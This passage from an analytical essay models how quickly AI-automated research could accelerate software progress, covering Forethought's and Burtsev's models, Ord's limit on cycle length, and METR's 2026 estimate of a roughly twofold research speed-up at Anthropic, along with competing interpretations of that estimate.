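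Tom Davidson of Forethought, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), accepts that these algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. The size of the effect depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare algorithms at today's scale with those of ten years ago, they credit the new algorithms with gains that nobody could have used at the old scale. If they compare every few months, compute grows little between measurements, and most of the measured gain would have happened without that growth. Davidson guesses that companies do the latter, and his argument depends on that guess until they publish the data, as he asks them to. If he is right, the companies' own estimates of r would hold up, but the argument does less to support the public estimates, which mostly compare models over many years.

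### What lower training compute does to the estimates

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. At almost the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer.

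This matters for estimating r because analysts attribute to software whatever progress compute does not explain. If a model used a third of the compute that people thought, its software was three times as efficient as they thought. But r depends on growth rates, so being off by the same factor every year would not change the estimate.

An error in public estimates that grew over time would change r. If the estimates were right for models from 2023 but three times too high for models from 2026, estimated software growth over those three years would be too low by 0.37 a year on the log scale. Adding this to Ho and Whitfill's figure for software growth would raise their OpenAI-based r from 0.96 to about 1.27, above the near-critical band on the assumptions used here.

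Most of the published estimates would not change, however, because they don't use recent training compute. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues both use training figures for language models that end in 2023, and Tadepalli's main figure comes from the price of running openly available models. With lower training compute, software would also explain more of the growth in AI's time horizon. That would raise Tadepalli's capability returns, but the 49 per cent would change little because efficiency is usually the constraint.

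The effect on Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent is harder to predict. They take the 6.5 points from the relationship between capability and estimated compute across models. If the compute estimates for the newest models are too high, the true relationship is steeper and the required gain is smaller, although the 6.5 would have to rise to about 11.5 to bring the required gain down to the 9 per cent observed. But if companies tended to introduce better algorithms in the models that used more compute, some of the apparent effect of compute may be due to software, which would make the true relationship flatter and the required gain larger.

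The statement covers one company and only most of its 2026 models. Commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, noted that Anthropic had confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning, but also that the largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Those models matter most for estimating growth at the frontier. To find out whether the error has grown, analysts would need the training compute of individual models since 2024, which Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish.

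## Would returns stay close to one as software nears its limits?

The estimates so far treat r as a single number because Jones's equation has constant exponents, a form that Ord calls convenient but very specific. That form can't hold near a physical ceiling, where r falls because no amount of research produces another doubling. Other changes raise r, such as AI taking over more of the research, so that each improvement in AI speeds up more of the work. A loop with r at one today could therefore move away from one in either direction, which would change the warning time.

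### How much room software might have

Forethought gets its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude by comparing AI training with human learning. It supposes that developers use 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can take over AI research, and that this AI then does as much per operation as a human expert's brain. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and thirty years of learning is about 10^9 seconds, so becoming an expert takes roughly 10^24 operations. AI training would then be 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. Both totals are uncertain, so Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude for this gap.

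The rest of the room for improvement comes from inefficiencies in human learning, the largest of which is a shortage of data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computation, language models learn best from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, so the same rule would call for 2 × 10^15 pieces of data, but a person who takes in one a second gets only 10^9 in thirty years. If the rule held for brains, a system with a better balance of size and data could match a brain with four to five orders of magnitude less computation.

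| Improvement on human learning | Forethought's guess at the gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
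| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Forethought lowers the high figure to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to catch up with human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Nobody has seen software improve by nearly this much. The largest recorded gain Forethought could find is a hundredfold increase over three years in the efficiency of training a system as good as GPT-2. It also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

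A less efficient first system also leaves more room for improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes training that system takes 10^29 operations, and estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of total room. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26. If a system able to automate AI research needed only 10^26, the gap to human learning would shrink to two orders of magnitude, and the total room to between 6 and 12.

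### How quickly r would fall

In Forethought's simulation, r falls in equal steps to zero at the limits. If it starts at r₀ and software has used up a share x of its room (counted in orders of magnitude), then:

r = r₀(1 − x)

Returns fall below one once software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to its limits, measured in orders of magnitude, where r₀ is the starting return. That fraction is a half if returns start at 2, a sixth if they start at 1.2, and a twenty-first if they start at 1.05. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, returns that start at 1.05 fall below one after software has improved 3.3-fold, which takes about a year if software is tripling annually. In that case, the pace of improvement peaks 1.5 per cent above where it began.

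The next table repeats the long-warning calculation with this fall included. It keeps λ at 0.5 and holds compute and staff fixed. Software starts out tripling each year and can improve by 11 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limit.

| r at the start | Years to a thousandfold gain, r constant | Years to a thousandfold gain, r falling | Years to a millionfold gain, r constant | Years to a millionfold gain, r falling |
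|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 48 |
| 1.05 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

On these assumptions, returns do not stay close to one. Even a loop that starts exactly at the threshold slows to half its original pace after using 30 per cent of the room for improvement. The fall in r adds about a year to the first thousandfold gain but decades to the millionfold gain, except where r starts well above one.

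Forethought warns that the assumption of a steady decline "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen much sooner if many of the remaining improvements require experiments that need more compute than anyone has. They might also stay near their present value until software is within a factor of ten of the limits, in which case the constant-r columns are nearly right.

Forethought's median r of 1.2 already includes part of the decline in returns as software nears its limits. Its estimate for 2025 was 1.7, with about ten orders of magnitude of software progress left. Spread evenly, that is a drop of 0.17 per order. Forethought expected about three orders of progress by 2030, so it subtracted 0.5. If full automation arrives after less software progress than Forethought assumed, r at that point would be higher than 1.2.

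The same uncertainty affects Chan and colleagues' calculation, which keeps r between 1.2 and 1.9. In that calculation, the pace reaches ten times today's in about a year and a half. If r instead falls steadily over 11 orders of magnitude, with λ at their value of 1.40, a loop that starts with r at 1.9 still easily passes a tenfold increase, but one that starts at 1.2 peaks at 1.7 times its original pace.

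### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev builds a ceiling into the delayed model described earlier. Capability x runs from 0 today to a frontier at 1, the most that the current way of building AI can deliver. The productivity of research, before any help from AI, falls as (1 − x)², so it is a quarter of today's level halfway to the frontier and a twenty-fifth of it at 0.8. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Meanwhile the share of AI's contributions that survives the development pipeline, χ, rises from a half towards one. The reproduction number is then:

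R_AI = aχ(1 − x)/2

The recursive gain a is the only input that differs between the scenarios. The reproduction numbers below come from the formula, and the times are Burtsev's.

| Scenario | a | R_AI today | R_AI at AGI | R_AI at superintelligence | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
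| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The specific numbers of years deserve little weight. Burtsev chose 24 years so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, based on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and a later expert panel with a median of 2050. The values of a and the positions of the two marks are also assumptions. If AGI were only six years away without feedback, the 11.8 years in the weakly supercritical case would shrink to a little over three. The comparison between rows is more useful. Compared with no feedback, the second stage is six times shorter when feedback barely crosses the threshold and 160 times shorter when feedback is strongest.

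In the weakly supercritical case, the loop is above the threshold only between about 0.11 and 0.30, and R_AI never exceeds 1.06. The loop is already fading when it reaches AGI, but the second stage is still short because a fading loop can speed research up a great deal. Ignoring the half-year delay, AI makes research about 3.6 times as productive at AGI and nine times as productive at superintelligence.

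The same scenario also comes closer than any other in the literature to keeping returns near one, because the rise in χ roughly cancels the shrinking room for software improvement for much of the way. Without the delay, the pace of progress stays within 10% of today's until AGI, although the loop crosses the threshold twice. Someone watching the pace would see nearly steady progress for 13 years and no sign of either crossing.

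Burtsev treats the frontier as the limit of one research paradigm, so a new architecture or training method could push it outwards. Suppose such a method moved the frontier from 1 to 1.5 just as the weakly supercritical loop reached AGI. The remaining room would double, so R_AI would jump from about 0.75 to 1.5, and the pace would immediately rise by almost 80 per cent. Burtsev expects there could be several such episodes, each ending as researchers exhaust the new room. A decline in r would not be evidence that the next method was far off.

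### Growth spurts

Returns can also fall long before software as a whole nears a limit, because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes whose compute costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two start equal, each accounts for half the cost. Improving A₂ tenfold cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, so A rises 1.8-fold. Improving A₂ a hundredfold raises A 1.98-fold, and no improvement in A₂ can more than double A. A one per cent gain in A₂ adds half a per cent to A at first, but less than a tenth of a per cent after the tenfold improvement.

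Such a growth spurt fades quickly. Suppose both processes are tripling in efficiency each year when AI learns to improve the second, which then starts to gain ninefold a year. The overall pace immediately rises by half, but it is only 25 per cent above the old pace after one year and 10 per cent above it after two. The initial rise is twice the 25 per cent used as a first sign in the long-warning calculation, yet it can happen without a self-sustaining loop and is nearly over in three years.

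Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as when engineers make a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as when they design a new architecture. That would make growth spurts likely. A spurt would continue, however, if AI started to speed up the process that is holding the rest back. A series of spurts, each beginning as the last one fades, would be hard to tell from a loop with r a little above one, and the difference might not matter to people trying to respond.

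Limits of this kind also depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that such ideas look modest in small experiments. A shortage of compute would then make good algorithms harder to find as well as less useful. If so, a loop running on a fixed stock of chips could stall well short of what the brain comparison suggests is possible.

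### A floor on the length of each cycle

Ord objects to how the standard model treats generation time. The model's equation makes the feedback continuous, so Ord replaces it with a series of steps, in which the nth trip round the loop takes time Tₙ and increases A.

On this account, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, and A grows without bound over those trips. Ord borrows an example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers took over doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. If no trip can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and there is no singularity however large each gain is.

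Growth can still be much faster than exponential. For example, if each trip around the loop adds the square of A's current level, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. In the continuous version of this rule, A would become infinite within the time of the first trip. With three-month trips, A stays finite, but software improves more than three-millionfold in 15 months.

Ord thinks generation time probably has a floor, because some steps of AI research need a minimum amount of time. Post-training improvements can take seconds or days, but Ord expects them to run out unless the underlying model also changes, which currently requires a training run. Chan and colleagues say such runs can take three months or more. If each generation multiplies A by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to speed up while generations get shorter, then settle at a fast exponential, and finally level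 off as software approaches its ceiling.

Whether the floor lengthens the warning depends on how low it is. Suppose every trip around the loop doubles software. With a floor of three months, software would take 5 to 13 years to use up the 20 to 53 doublings in Forethought's range. With a floor of one week, it would take 5 to 12 months. The floor also makes little difference to a loop close to the threshold, whose doubling time hardly changes for years. It rules out the last stage of a strong explosion, which the limits on software would probably cut short anyway. Ord similarly points out that a process that runs ten times faster still delivers a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of its curve doesn't change.

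### What could push returns up

Early in the process, the forces that raise r could easily be stronger than the limits. The clearest of these forces is deeper automation, because in Tadepalli's model the tasks that only humans can do limit the overall pace. If a company's chips supply a hundred times as much research labour as its human staff, then at Tadepalli's baseline for how easily tasks substitute for one another, the benefit of better AI depends heavily on how many tasks AI can do at all.

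| Share of tasks AI can do | Extra research from a one per cent gain in AI efficiency | Returns from efficiency alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.66% | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1.06 |

The last column multiplies the middle one by 1.07, Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency returns. It leaves out the separate boost from automating more tasks, so true returns would be higher as automation increases. Even so, with the same software trend, the loop appears to fade at 90 per cent automation and barely sustain itself at 99 per cent. Finding r well below one at 90 per cent automation would therefore be little help in predicting what happens at 99 per cent.

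Better research judgement could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck. They cite Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, in which its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Judgement matters most when compute for experiments is scarce, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. If better judgement raised labour's share of the research input from 0.5 to 0.6, an r of 1 would become 1.2 in Forethought's version of the equation.

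A one-time improvement in judgement would speed up research without changing r. Judgement raises r only if it keeps improving as software improves. There is some reason to expect it to plateau, because researchers learn judgement partly from the results of large experiments, and a company with fixed compute cannot run many more of them.

Automation also stops adding to r once AI does everything, while the pressure from limits keeps growing. r would therefore most naturally rise and then fall, as in Burtsev's scenarios. In the weakly supercritical one, R_AI starts at 0.75 and returns to that level at AGI. The height of the peak, and whether it comes before or after AI becomes dangerous, matter more than whether r is close to one in any particular year.

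### Whether limits would lengthen the warning

The limits add useful time only if they slow progress before AI can do serious harm. In the table of thousandfold and millionfold gains, most of the extra time comes after the thousandfold mark. Forethought's illustration of a millionfold gain begins with a company that already has 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Such a company would be very powerful from the start, so a good part of the danger probably arises within the first few orders of magnitude, where a falling r adds only about a year.

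Even that delay shrinks if software progress starts eight times faster. The time to a thousandfold gain at r₀ = 1 then falls from 7.7 years to just under one, and the time to a millionfold gain falls from 48 years to six. A six-year delay would be worthwhile if only the later stages were dangerous. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it does so in general. They say this would give society more time to respond, but it also means that the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks could arrive while software was still far from its limits.

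Limits would help most if Erdil and Barnett are right that only about one order of magnitude is available. Software alone could then add only a tenfold improvement after automation, which would hardly be an explosion. Evidence for such a low ceiling would be very valuable, but the usual statistics would not reveal it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that a fall in the compute needed for a given result gives no information about the best performance anyone can reach. Scoring 50 per cent on a test could take less compute every year while the top score stayed at 75 per cent. Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude refers to how much more capable a system could become on fixed training compute, and it thinks the room for reducing the compute needed for a given ability could be much smaller. A company could therefore hit one ceiling while its records showed steady progress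 towards the other.

Better chips, and more of them, would allow further growth as software nears its limits. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude, and that producing more chips using energy available on Earth could add about five more. These feedback loops are slower than the software loop, but Forethought thinks they are more likely to accelerate on their own, with a probability of about 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, compared with 50 per cent for software.

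Forethought finds it fairly plausible that software will improve rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slow, and that progress will later pick up again as AI improves the design and production of chips. At eight times today's pace, the first stage would last about nine months. The slowdown could last for years, which would give governments a second chance to prepare, unless AI a thousand times more efficient had already caused the harm they were preparing for.

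## What the 2026 speed-up at Anthropic shows about returns

Analysts had to guess at most of the quantities in the last two sections because outsiders had never closely studied a leading company's research loop. In November 2026 METR published the closest thing yet to a measurement, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessing that AI accounted for most of the increase. If better software alone had caused that speed-up within a year, r would be well above one and there would be no long warning.

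### What METR measured

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

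In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It notes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together.

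The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
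| AECI, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR gives two possible reasons for the low figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

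People outside the company would have had trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single step up, with Anthropic's large Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

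Even Anthropic was unsure whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Governments reading the public version would probably have concluded that the speed-up was smaller than it was.

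### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but says this figure is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

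The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, used these figures to estimate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The calculation is roughly that the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80 per cent of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which gives 1.7.

A speed-up of that size requires a much larger one for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger for a doubling of overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts.) Overall progress comes from both training compute and software, so if compute growth has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress depends about equally on labour and on compute for experiments,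 so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after some months, AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

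Other evidence suggests the gain was at least twofold. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

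The weakest step in Cotra's argument is probably the squaring, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour and experimental compute are instead complements, with ρ at −0.5 in the formula from the section on estimates, twelve times as much labour raises research input 2.4-fold, compared with 3.5-fold in Cotra's version. If software supplied half of earlier progress, a rise in its pace by the same factor of 2.4 would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

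The match may be a coincidence, since staff probably overestimate their gains and harder ideas would absorb some of the extra labour. But the two versions lead to very different forecasts. Cotra's version has no ceiling, whereas with ρ at −0.5, no amount of labour could raise research input more than fourfold, so the speed-up would already be more than half complete.

### Other explanations of the same data

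The main alternative to the AI explanation is that Anthropic adopted an older advance late. In a comment on the METR result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous author compares individual companies' scores on the public version of the index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then kept rising at that rate. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024 but began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

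Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as in early 2024, and it is not. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up also came from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

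That explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It would also explain why METR's figure is only 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, because the earlier period then already contains OpenAI's speed-up. But it does not explain why METR thinks AI is mainly responsible for the *current* pace. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on the compute for each stage of training that nostalgebraist did not see, and the public cannot check how METR weighed that data.

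A second possibility is a jump combined with a smaller speed-up. METR rejects the idea that a jump at Mythos explains everything, but in *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from one unusually large model is not evidence about returns to research. If this version is right, only the steeper trend could be a sign of feedback, and only to the extent that AI caused it.

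Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether benchmark scores measure research ability. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of tasks that AI completes in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths that forecasters infer from scores on the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant, they would not affect estimates of the pace of progress, which depend on growth rather than level. But Naam finds that the task length in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. AI's usefulness in research may therefore be growing more slowly than AECI.

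OpenAI's account falls somewhere between these readings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, and that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It warned that overall progress probably would not keep up with those measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Forecasts that follow from the figure

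The result changed some forecasts a lot. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

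These dates do not depend much on r. Lifland and colleagues reach a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 if the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and their more careful versions of this extrapolation give July or September. Extrapolating Anthropic's published record of how much research AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027, partly because it also assumes that AI already has better research judgement. Requiring the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later.

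Feedback therefore brings the date forward by five to seven months compared with the July and September forecasts. The warning before AI takes over research would be only slightly longer if returns were near the threshold than if they were above it. The speed of progress afterwards would still depend on r.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these two questions. Davidson takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute. He divides the loop into three stages:

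- A rise in capability has brought more research labour than he expected, so this stage is much stronger than he thought. Cunningham and colleagues had called the same step the most uncertain when their figures put the loop at about half the strength it needed.
- Extra labour has sped up progress about twofold without running into a shortage of compute. That rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but a bottleneck could still appear later, and much software progress may depend on ever larger training runs.
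- Research effort has brought slightly more capability than he expected, partly because reinforcement learning made progress easier.

Under the ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) from the section on estimates, a speed-up of 2.4 is possible only if ρ is above about −0.8. An estimate of −0.5 is consistent with METR's figure, but economists who put ρ at −1 or lower would have to conclude that the figure is wrong or that something else caused the speed-up.

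Davidson concludes that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it did not accelerate after that, and that whether it would keep accelerating "could go either way". If both that estimate and METR's are right, much of the initial speed-up has already happened at Anthropic, and the jump from full automation would be smaller than the eightfold median in Forethought's simulation. The speed-up would have come gradually, which leaves more time to react than a sudden jump, though part of that time has already passed.

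Cotra's forecast depends on whether AI capabilities keep improving and each improvement speeds up researchers further. If so, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires the acceleration to compound, so ε must stay positive for many doublings of software. If ε is close to zero, Anthropic keeps its new pace, which is fast enough to be alarming but does not lead to an explosion.

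### What a 1.7-fold speed-up implies about r

In the standard model the pace varies as A^ε, so the exponent follows from two observations:

ε = ln(rise in the pace) / ln(gain in software)

Suppose better software caused the whole 1.7-fold rise within a year. If software tripled in that time, as the older estimates suggest, ε is 0.53/1.10, or 0.48. If it improved tenfold, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, ε is 0.53/2.30, or 0.23. Near-critical exponents are at most 0.05 from zero, so either value would put the loop far above the threshold. If β is one, r would be between 1.23 and 1.48.

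The two assumptions about software lead to the same forecast, that the pace should double again in about 11 months. A larger gain gives a lower exponent but also means software is growing faster, and the two effects cancel exactly.

This simple calculation leaves out three things, one of which raises the exponent. The 1.7 refers to overall progress, so if growth in training compute did not speed up, all of the acceleration must have come from software. If software supplied half of earlier progress, it must now be improving 2.4 times as fast as before.

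The other two lower it. Research staff and compute kept growing during the year, and in the past that growth roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A self-sustaining loop has to offset that difficulty without growth in staff or compute. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, these inputs grow by 1.15 a year on the log scale. The amount to subtract from the rise in the pace is therefore 1.15 times λ, or 0.58 if λ is 0.5.

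AI also became a better researcher partly because companies trained it with more compute. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in AI's time horizon to software, and most of the rest would disappear if training compute stayed fixed. The last row of the table therefore removes half of the speed-up that AI provided. These corrections are rough and assume λ = 0.5.

| What the calculation includes | ε if software tripled | ε if software improved tenfold | Time until the pace doubles again |
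|---|---|---|---|
| The 1.7-fold rise, all from better software | 0.48 | 0.23 | 11 months |
| A 2.4-fold rise in the pace of software | 0.80 | 0.38 | 7 months |
| The same, without growth in staff and research compute | 0.27 | 0.13 | 20 months |
| The same, also without larger training runs | −0.12 | −0.06 | never |

In the last row the loop is fading, but that result depends on λ. If λ were 0.3, Forethought's median, ε would be between 0.04 and 0.08 and the pace would take more than five years to double again. So on plausible assumptions, the same measurement can come from a loop that is strongly supercritical, near-critical or subcritical.

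The table also leaves out the chips that companies have moved from other uses to running AI researchers. OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to its own coding systems grew 100-fold in six months gives an idea of the scale. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson reports similar growth in the value of the company's coding-agent use at public prices, since doubling every month for six months is a 64-fold increase.

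A 100-fold increase in the compute that runs AI researchers is between six and seven doublings. If each doubling made software progress only 14 per cent faster, the shift alone would produce the whole 2.4-fold rise. That is a modest assumption, because with λ at 0.5, doubling all research labour would make progress 41 per cent faster. Anthropic may have moved less compute to running AI researchers than OpenAI did, but nobody outside the company knows.

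Better software did cause the speed-up in the sense that companies moved the compute because the software had become good enough to be worth running. A hundred times as many copies of a 2023 model would have done little for research. The extra compute is also part of the wider feedback that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model. But a company can move its existing research compute to AI workers only once. If the share running them has grown 100-fold, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it now stood at 10 per cent and kept doubling every month, the company would run out of research compute to move in a little over three months. After that, the AI workforce could grow only as fast as the company's chips and the efficiency of its software, and a speed-up that depended on moving compute would look like a temporary burst of growth.

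All of these exponents, like Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, apply to a loop in which people still do part of the work, so r could be higher or lower once AI does all of it.

### The same puzzle in earlier data

OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 is a check on the simple calculation, because AI agents can hardly have caused it. The pace doubled, so the same formula gives an exponent of 0.63 if software tripled over the year and 0.30 if it improved tenfold. Both are higher than the figures for Anthropic. A feedback loop with such an exponent should have doubled its pace again in about nine months, but nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's scores rose in a roughly straight line after the break. The speed-up probably came from a single change of training method, yet the formula would have led to a forecast of an explosion in early 2025.

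The length of task that AI can complete shows an earlier speed-up, which is ambiguous in a similar way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. By METR's later figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023, which is about 1.5 times as fast. If software improved 27-fold in the roughly three years between the midpoints of the earlier and later data, the simple formula gives an exponent of about 0.12. That would also count as well above the near-critical band, even though AI did very little research in those years.

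Part of the change may come from the measurements. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate for the version of GPT-4 released in November 2023 fell from nine minutes to four. Lowering an early point like that makes the later trend steeper, even though the models have not changed.

The choice of period also affects estimates of r. Tadepalli's baseline for horizon growth is 1.93 a year on the log scale, or a doubling every 131 days. At the 196-day doubling time, growth would be 1.29 a year, and the capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 2.3. They would still be above one, and efficiency would still be more likely to be the constraint.

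People who noticed the change at the time disagreed about what it meant. Epoch AI, whose test for acceleration included the time horizon, credited reasoning models. The essay *METR Time Horizons* measured an even faster doubling, every three and a half months, and noted that the Epoch Capabilities Index had also begun rising about twice as fast in early 2024. It argued that at least one of three things had to be true: AI would max out the benchmarks before reaching human-level ability across the board, the fast pace would slow considerably in 2026 or 2027, or AI with that ability would arrive in the late 2020s.

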